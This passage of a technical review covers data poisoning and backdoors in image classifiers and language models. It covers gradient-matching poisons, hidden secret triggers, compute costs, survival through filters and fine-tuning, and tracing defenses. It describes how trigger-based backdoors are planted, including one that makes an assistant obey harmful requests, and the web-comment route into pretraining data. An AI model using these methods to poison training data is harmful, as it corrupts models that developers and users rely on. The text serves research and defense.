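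The initial 10% are the runs in which the network already gave the chosen answer. The attack changed the answer in 547 of the other 1,800 runs, or about 30%. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect, so the influence estimates clearly helped. Replacing the 100 examples with copies of the test image under the false label usually worked better, but the victim could easily find those copies.

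The network trained on the edited images only during the last epoch. When Rosser and colleagues started the retraining earlier, so that the network trained on the edited images for longer, the effect weakened. They suggest that a longer run gives the model time to recover and lets errors in the first-order estimate build up. The poisons in Witches' Brew worked on networks trained from new random weights, which is a harder test.

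Edits made for one architecture sometimes worked on another. In 300 runs with a residual network and a plain convolutional network, the edits often raised the probability of the chosen class by 20 to 50 percentage points when the victim had the other architecture. Rosser and colleagues still call this transfer "weak and asymmetric." Edits made on the convolutional network generally transferred better, and some pairs of classes worked far better than others.

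**Limited effects on language models.** Rosser and colleagues next attacked a transformer with 4.8 million parameters that had learned Caesar ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tried to make the model move letters by a different number of places than its instructions specified. To do this, they changed the embeddings of 100 training examples directly, which a real attacker couldn't do. The intended wrong answer became more likely, but in the case they show in detail, the model still gave the correct answer a high probability.

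The attack worked better when the model already gave the wrong answer some probability. The correlation was moderate, at 0.36 for an alphabet of 26 letters and 0.65 for one of 29. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the method mainly amplifies behavior that a model has already learned. If so, how useful it is to an attacker depends on what the model learned from the rest of the data.

In the most realistic test, a language model with 8 million parameters trained on about 2.1 million short stories. The attack was meant to make the model predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee." It replaced about a tenth of the tokens in each of 100 stories, out of the 64,000 in the last stretch of training. The chosen animal gained more probability than the eight uninvolved animals, but the order of the model's predictions changed at only about 0.1% of the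 relevant positions.

The edits were also easy to see. One story began "Once upon a stern there one." Rosser and colleagues acknowledge having no good evidence that the attack would survive full pretraining (the long first stage of a language model's training) or the fine-tuning that follows.

### Secrets that never appear in the data

Gradient matching has had more success with pretraining. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses it to help the owner of a dataset tell whether someone else's language model trained on it. Before publishing the dataset, the owner adds a few crafted texts. A model that trains on them learns to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although the two never appear together in the data.

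Bouaziz and colleagues confirm that including the secret itself in the dataset works better than their indirect approach. But a developer can stop a model from repeating passages in its training data, which would hide the evidence. The indirect approach works like Witches' Brew, with the secret prompt and response in place of the mislabeled otter. They adapted the idea from *Data Taggants*, their earlier method for tracing image datasets.

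To search with gradients, they let each position in a text hold a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The solver feeds the model the corresponding mixture of embeddings and can adjust the proportions gradually because they are continuous. At the end, it draws one real token for each position. This technique comes from research on adversarial text, which is designed to fool a model that has already been trained, not to influence its training. Wallace et al. and Rosser et al. also took their methods for choosing tokens from that research.

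To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely continuations. Because the response consists of random tokens, the owner can calculate how often this would happen by chance. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model not trained on the dataset has a 20 in 49,136 (0.04%) chance of ranking a given random token in its top 20. With four secrets and one response token for each, the chance that all four appear in the top 20 is about 1 in 36 trillion. The owner needs only the model's top 20 tokens, which some commercial services reveal, not its weights or full list of probabilities.

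Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used one model to craft the texts, then trained another model from new random weights on 5 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest model. The crafted texts made up less than 0.005% of those tokens. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probability of such a close match by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks did not change noticeably.

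Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether the method works only because the texts contain pieces of the secret prompt, as their printed example does. They built simpler poisons that paired single tokens from the prompt with tokens from the response. With the 360-million-parameter model, the chance probability fell only to 10⁻⁴ for these poisons, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for those crafted by gradient matching, so the optimization contributes more than word associations do.

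Larger models appeared to learn the secrets more reliably. But the largest model also trained on twice as many tokens, so at the same share of poison it saw twice as many poisoned tokens, and the comparison does not separate the effect of model size from that of the extra poison. The transfer results are clearer. For a victim with 135 million parameters, poisons from a surrogate of the same size gave a chance probability of about 10⁻³, and those from the 1.4-billion-parameter surrogate gave about 10⁻¹⁰. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not claim that the poisons would work with a different one.

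The texts their method produces are mostly gibberish, which is a serious weakness for both tracing and attack. A publicly available quality classifier labeled every one of them as low quality, and many developers filter web text this way before training. Bouaziz and colleagues also ended their experiments after pretraining, so they did not test whether a model would keep the secret through later fine-tuning. They warn that someone could use the method to teach harmful behavior, but they tested only random responses to random prompts.

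### Distilling text for fine-tuning

Researchers in dataset distillation have used gradient matching to write readable text. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, replace a fine-tuning dataset with a few synthetic examples. Their method, GradMM, alternates between adjusting the examples' embeddings so that their gradient becomes more like that of the real data and moving each embedding to a nearby real token. It chooses each token from the 200 to which a language model assigns the highest probability at that point in the sentence. Each round brings the embeddings and the tokens closer together.

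Restricting the choice to likely tokens makes the text readable and also improves accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, fine-tuning on the readable examples gave 90.0% accuracy. Choosing the nearest token from the whole vocabulary produced unrelated words and gave 80.8%. GradMM also matches only the gradient of the model's last layer, which more than halved the time and memory without reducing accuracy.

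Nguyen and colleagues match gradients only at the pretrained model, which they argue is enough because fine-tuning changes the parameters little. If the two gradients differ by at most ε at the start, fine-tuning moves the parameters by at most δ, and the curvature of both losses is at most β, then the gradients never differ by more than 2βδ + ε. This bound can stay small for a short run, but only if the gradients agree in size as well as direction, and GradMM's cosine similarity compares only direction.

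The next table gives the accuracy of Phi, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on different kinds of examples. "Selected" is the best of three methods that choose real examples, and "prompted" is the better of two ways of asking a language model to write examples.

| Dataset | Examples | GradMM | Selected | Prompted | 1,000 real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5 | 87.0% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 91.2% |
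| SST-2 | 100 | 90.0% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 91.2% |
| Tweet emotions | 5 | 84.2% | 56.5% | 78.1% | 96.3% |
| Tweet emotions | 100 | 86.4% | 86.1% | 84.8% | 96.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 5 | 82.6% | 73.7% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 88.4% |

GradMM is most useful with very few examples. With five it has a clear lead, but with 100 it is less than a point ahead of selected real examples. Its examples also transferred to other language models, though not always better than real ones. Across six tests on Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B with 20 examples, GradMM had the highest accuracy in three, tied in one and was less accurate than real examples in two.

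Pakdamansavoji and colleagues extend GradMM to unlabeled text. The data must first be sorted into groups, for example by automatic clustering. The method then replaces the labels with the tokens that the model predicts more often in one group than in the others. With five examples distilled from 50, it beat the best selection method by an average of 10 points over five datasets, although on tweets it did no better than selection.

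They also found that distillation does not need to process all the data. When they had labels, choosing 50 of 1,000 examples at random and distilling those to five gave an average accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 82.7% for distilling all 1,000 directly. It also took 30% less time. All of these experiments use Phi on classification tasks with short answers, so they do not show that a handful of texts could teach a model to write code or hold a conversation.

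### What the distillers and the attackers share

Winter Soldier and GradMM solve nearly the same problem under different conditions.

| | Winter Soldier | GradMM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient to imitate | That of the secret prompt and response | That of real examples |
| Model state | One model trained on clean data | The pretrained model, before fine-tuning |
| Part of the gradient | All parameters | Last layer |
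| Handling of words | Mixtures of tokens at each position | Alternation between embeddings and real tokens |
| Readable text | No | Yes |
| Share of the training data | Under 0.005% | All of it |
| Training that follows | Pretraining from random weights | Short fine-tuning |

Both measure the match with cosine similarity. Nguyen and colleagues cite work on gradient inversion as the source of this measure, so the link between distillation and privacy attacks extends to work on text. Bouaziz and colleagues cite no work on distillation.

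GradMM's method for keeping text readable addresses the main weakness of Winter Soldier, but neither paper shows whether a poisoner could use it. Restricting the choice of tokens makes the gradient harder to match, which probably matters more to a poisoner who controls only a tiny share of the data than to a distiller.

The link to gradient inversion also raises doubts about privacy. Nguyen and colleagues say that GradMM protects the people whose data it replaces, since the synthetic examples are not copies of real ones. But gradient inversion recovers private examples by matching their gradient, and GradMM also matches a gradient, though it uses many real examples at once and limits the choice of words. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues, who use the same solver, show synthetic examples that combine phrases from several real ones. A distilled dataset could therefore reveal parts of the original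 even if it contains no complete example from it.

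## What cheaper hypergradients would give an attacker

Engstrom and colleagues used exact hypergradients to poison an image classifier, and Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient matching to plant secrets in small language models. No published attack seems to have used exact hypergradients to poison the pretraining of a large language model. Such an attack would have to be affordable and work on a training run that the attacker cannot see. It would also have to achieve something that handwritten or randomly generated poisons do not, since those need no hypergradients.

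### Computing costs

In the earlier example, with 4,096 training steps and 16 branches, REPLAY trains the model four times for each hypergradient. An attack with, say, 50 outer steps would therefore run training 200 times, plus the backward passes. *MAGIC* reports that one hypergradient takes three to five times as much computation as training in practice, so 50 would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs.

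The amount of computation depends on the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 13 billion. The table estimates the computation for three of these models, using the common rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token.

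| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations for one run | Operations for 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 8.1 × 10²² |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model on four servers with H100 processors. Two hundred such runs would take 75 days on the same servers, which a well-funded group could afford. For the smallest model, 200 runs take half as much computation as a single run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Commercial models are far too large for this. Even xAI could not repeat the training of Grok 4, its 2025 model, 200 times. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that training Grok 4 once took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25,000 times as many as the largest model in the table.

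More efficient hypergradients would not help an outside attacker much. Even if each one took no more computation than a single training run, the attack would still take as much as 50 runs, so an outsider has to craft the poisons on a small surrogate. A more efficient method would allow a larger surrogate or more outer steps, but the attack would still depend on whether the poisons transfer to the victim's model.

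Truncation saves less computation for an attacker than for a developer. Engstrom and colleagues could differentiate through only the end of the training run when selecting data, because they chose the step at which to measure the effect of extra examples. An attacker who puts poisoned data on the web cannot choose when a victim's model will train on it.

### A training run the attacker cannot see

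An outsider does not know the victim's starting weights, optimizer settings, tokenizer or data order. They also don't know which poisons will get through the filters or what further training will follow.

Some of this uncertainty would remain even with a perfect method. *MAGIC* divides the error in predicting a model's output into the gap between the prediction and the average output over many training runs on the same data, which a better method can reduce, and the random variation between those runs, which no method can predict from the data alone. The near-perfect predictions in *MAGIC* apply to one particular run, with the same starting weights and data order each time. A developer can save both and repeat the run, but an attacker has to average over many surrogate runs, as MetaPoison did, which increases the amount of computation again.

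Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, give some idea of how much data order matters. They fine-tuned a language model on 236 short texts in five different orders, and each time used the method from *MAGIC* to score each text's influence on the model on questions about animal welfare. In all five orders, the ten most influential texts came from the half of the data that dealt with animal welfare, but the individual texts varied. The most consistent one that they describe made the top ten in four of the five orders, and several others did in three. An attacker could probably use a surrogate to learn what kind of text influences a model, but edits tuned to a single run may lose their effect in another.

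Optimized data do carry over to some unfamiliar training runs. The image poisons by Engstrom and colleagues kept about 70% of their effect under a standard training routine, MetaPoison worked on other architectures, and the secrets in *Winter Soldier* carried over to newly initialized language models. But the clearest improvement in *Winter Soldier* came from a surrogate ten times as large as the victim. An outsider attacking a commercial model would have a surrogate thousands of times smaller than the victim. The evidence for transfer from small models to large ones comes from harmless uses, such as DataRater's text scores and the example weights that Driss and colleagues learned. Those methods score or weight whole texts, and much of what makes a text useful is probably the same for many models. A poison that depends on exact tokens is probably less likely to transfer.

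Nobody seems to have tested text optimized on a small surrogate model against a much larger model with a different tokenizer, a realistic data filter and post-training (the additional training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant). Separate experiments give some idea of how filters and post-training affect unoptimized poisons.

**Filters.** Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider adds to other people's web pages, for example in a comment section, would end up in training data. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and with the filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. They multiplied three probabilities:

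- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section that their software could detect.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments that they inserted into copies of those pages.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for text statistics, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, although Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction. They note that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison overstates the risk, because the inserted comments averaged only 37.5 words and the rest of each page was ordinary text. The researchers didn't post anything on live websites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam protection. They ruled out advertisements as a route into this kind of dataset, because an advertisement's text loads separately and doesn't appear in the saved page.

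Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the biased claims written in ordinary prose. The texts in *Winter Soldier* were mostly gibberish, so rewriting would probably destroy them.

**Post-training.** Graf and colleagues then trained models on data containing short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements supporting the favored company. The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size. "Low" means poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and "high" means 0.1%.

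| Parameters | Pretrained, low | Pretrained, high | Fine-tuned, low | Fine-tuned, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Larger models were at least as easy to influence during pretraining, but fine-tuning on clean conversations removed more of the effect from them. The test used only 20 held-out statement pairs for each of three pairs of companies, so the remaining effect of two or three points in the largest model could be chance.

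Backdoors may last longer, because clean conversations never contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, and they call earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it inconclusive. In one study they cite, backdoors from pretraining survived fine-tuning in models with up to seven billion parameters. In another, larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but the researchers had not introduced it during pretraining.

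### What simple poisons already achieve

Souly and colleagues showed that a pretraining backdoor does not need optimized text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the configurations used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and the others used half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each consisted of the beginning of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

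Poisoning 250 documents was enough to backdoor models of every size, but 100 were not. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is already noticeable. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers need a fixed share of the data. A share of 0.1%, as in one such study, would be 260 million tokens for the largest model.

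The number of poisons also mattered more than their share of the training data in other experiments. When Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to add a backdoor that switches its output from English to German, success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. Putting many poisons in the same batch made each one less effective, and the researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. They also fine-tuned an assistant to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisons needed.

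These backdoors are simple, and other behaviors may need more poison. The number of poisons needed was also observed to stay constant only in models up to 13 billion parameters, but commercial models train on far more data. In the language-switching test, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisons.

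Graf and colleagues combine the 250-document figure with their own estimate and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. This probably understates the effort, because the documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. An attacker would need more than 8,000 such comments to supply the same number of poisoned tokens. No experiment has tested whether the number of documents or the number of tokens determines success.

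People can also influence training data openly. Brazilek and colleagues studied 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare. One of the three researchers belongs to the group. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules, so they are advocacy rather than an attack, but they show that influencing training data this way takes little technical skill.

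Their fine-tuning data included 118 texts from these edits and 118 from unrelated Wikipedia articles. When they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the edits alone, its perplexity on those texts fell from 11.9 to 8.4. When they fine-tuned it on the unrelated texts instead, its perplexity on the edits was 12.4. In a separate test on an eight-billion-parameter model, they compared each edited section with another section of the same article, so chance was 50%. Edited sections made up 68% of the texts whose training gradients best matched questions about animal welfare, and 52% of those that best matched general questions about the same companies and organizations.

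Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its topic, but their experiments support a weaker claim. The edits made up half the data in the influence test, whereas in pretraining they would be a tiny fraction. Any text about animal welfare might have had the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they need a comparison with such text. They measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

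### What optimization could add

Optimization most clearly helps an attacker by hiding the attack. A document made by Souly and colleagues contains both the trigger and the unwanted behavior, so a developer who suspects either can search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, the secret prompt and response never appear together. But optimization did not clearly reduce the amount of poison. The crafted texts for the largest model made up at most 0.005% of 10 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, about the same as the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 simple documents. This comparison is rough because the two attacks have different goals.

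A smaller poison budget would help an attacker only in some situations, because someone who can place 50 documents on the web can usually place 250. It matters more when the attacker has limited access, as a contractor who writes a few fine-tuning examples might, or when the behavior is too complex to teach with a few hundred plain documents. The existing evidence is discouraging for attackers, since Infusion edited 100 stories and hardly changed a small language model's predictions.

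**Loss of overall accuracy.** Availability poisoning is where optimization has made the largest measured difference, at least for image classifiers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage in language models without optimizing the poisons. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on ordinary text, to which they added chat messages that contained a trigger followed by random characters or French translations. The added messages made up a share ε of the training tokens. They then measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with an otherwise identical clean model. It approximately followed a power law,

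Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

and the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training and grew with the size of the model.

The implicit formula would suggest an exponent of 2. If g is the gradient of the loss on the poisons minus the gradient on the clean data, a small share ε of poison moves the trained parameters by −εH⁻¹g. The clean model is at the minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so a movement proportional to ε raises that loss by an amount proportional to ε². For example, the two-point model without a penalty outputs 2. If a share ε of its data has the label 8, it outputs 2 + 6ε and the outer loss rises from 0 to 18ε², so halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter.

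Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 whenever the losses are smooth and the clean optimum has positive curvature in every direction. They attribute the fractional exponent to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner can limit the effect of poisons by cutting off extreme values, but this also discards useful information, and the best cutoff changes with the amount of poison. In a regression model that they can solve exactly, the probability of a value above t is t⁻ᑫ. The damage with the best cutoff then depends on how much data there is per parameter:

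| Data per parameter | Exponent a | Exponent for q = 2 | Damage when poison falls to 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, so a single poison can dominate a parameter | q/(q + 2) | 0.5 | Falls to 1/10 |
| Abundant, so clean examples dilute every poison | 2 − 2/q | 1 | Falls to 1/100 |

A small amount of poison can therefore do more damage than the quadratic rule suggests, especially when data are scarce. To link this to real language models, Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time acts like the cutoff, because the model has not yet learned much along the flat directions of the loss.

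All the poisons in these experiments share one trigger, so a model may learn to keep the unwanted text separate from ordinary text. Poisons optimized to harm clean performance could do much more damage. But the attack by Engstrom and colleagues altered 2.5% of the training images. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share would be 6.5 billion tokens, about 15,000 times as many as the 250 backdoor documents contained. A developer would also probably notice a large loss of accuracy before releasing the model, and could retrain it without the suspect data.

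### Tracing poisons with the same gradients

A developer who finds a harmful output can compute an influence score for every training example and inspect the highest-scoring ones first. *MAGIC* tests how well such scores predict the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse as the share of data removed rose toward 20%.

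Explaining one output of the CIFAR-10 model took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For a pretrained commercial model, one output would take several times the computation of the training run, so exact tracing is practical mainly for fine-tuning. Training must also be metasmooth. If it isn't, *MAGIC* suggests training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the developer then can't trace the effect of anything the model learned in those steps.

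A developer who wants to explain many outputs can save computation by accepting less accurate influence scores. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from any weighted sum of the outputs' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* introduces SPELL, which picks informative sums and estimates each output's scores from the results. Each backward pass also needs a forward-mode pass. The table gives the average correlation for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data.

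| Model | 50 backward passes | 100 backward passes | 500 backward passes (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Language model, 92 million parameters | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the passes, the method keeps less than 40% of the exact correlation. A developer with many examples of one harmful behavior doesn't need this compromise, because a single pass through the examples' summed loss gives exact scores for the behavior as a whole.

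These tests removed random examples, and poisons may be harder to trace. An influence function measures the effect of a small change in an example's weight, and this effect can be tiny when there are more poisons than the backdoor needs. Suppose that n poisons give a backdoor a success rate of 1 − e^(−n/50). With 250 poisons, the rate is 99.3%. The slope at that point predicts that removing all of them would lower the rate by only 3.4 points, but it would fall to zero. The poisons might still rank above the clean examples, but noise can easily hide such small scores.

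*Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a method for tracing poisons in image classifiers, motivated by the finding that standard influence methods often miss the examples responsible. The method recomputes influence scores after transformations that should break the link between the poisons and the affected output, then flags the training examples whose scores drop sharply.

The Wikipedia experiment is the closest to a test of exact tracing on text, since the scores picked out texts from a known source in all five runs. But those texts openly discussed the subject of the questions, so a keyword search would have found most of them. It is harder to trace texts like those in *Winter Soldier*, which have no obvious connection to the behavior they cause.

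Tracing also requires a known harmful output, which a developer may not have if the trigger is secret. Graf and colleagues suggest defenses that do not need one. Developers could filter comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare copies of a page from different dates to spot recent additions. Website owners could require people to log in before posting. These defenses do not require hypergradients, and they work equally well whether or not the attacker has optimized the text.

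### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The argument that attackers gain more is that they can work at a smaller scale than developers. An attacker needs only one behavior to work, can craft the poisons on a small surrogate, and may reach several developers who collect the same web text. A developer has to discover the harmful behavior and then trace the poisons through the full training run. Hypergradients that take less compute would let attackers use larger surrogates, which improved transfer in *Winter Soldier*. If the number of poisons needed stays nearly constant as datasets grow, the poisons will also make up a smaller share of each new dataset.

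However, more efficient hypergradients would not solve most of the attacker's problems, such as learning the victim's tokenizer or getting texts past a quality filter. A standard classifier flagged every text made for *Winter Soldier*. An attacker who can place 250 documents can already create a simple backdoor in a pretrained model, so optimization adds little there. It would become more valuable if developers learned to filter out simple poisons, because attackers would then have a reason to hide their poisons better.

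A developer defending against poisoning knows the data, their order, the optimizer and the post-training procedure, all of which the attacker must guess. The developer also acts after the attacker has committed to a set of poisons. Even if nobody attacks them, developers have a reason to compute hypergradients, since better data selection improves their models. DataRater suggests that they can do much of this work with small models.

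A developer who knows the training run still doesn't know what the poison looks like, though, and data selection offers little protection against a backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior unchanged. The developer's advantage is therefore most convincing in fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough to trace and the developer can examine many suspicious outputs. In pretraining, exact hypergradients at full scale take too much compute for either side, so the attacker has to rely on transfer from a small surrogate, and the developer on filters and on knowing where the data came from.
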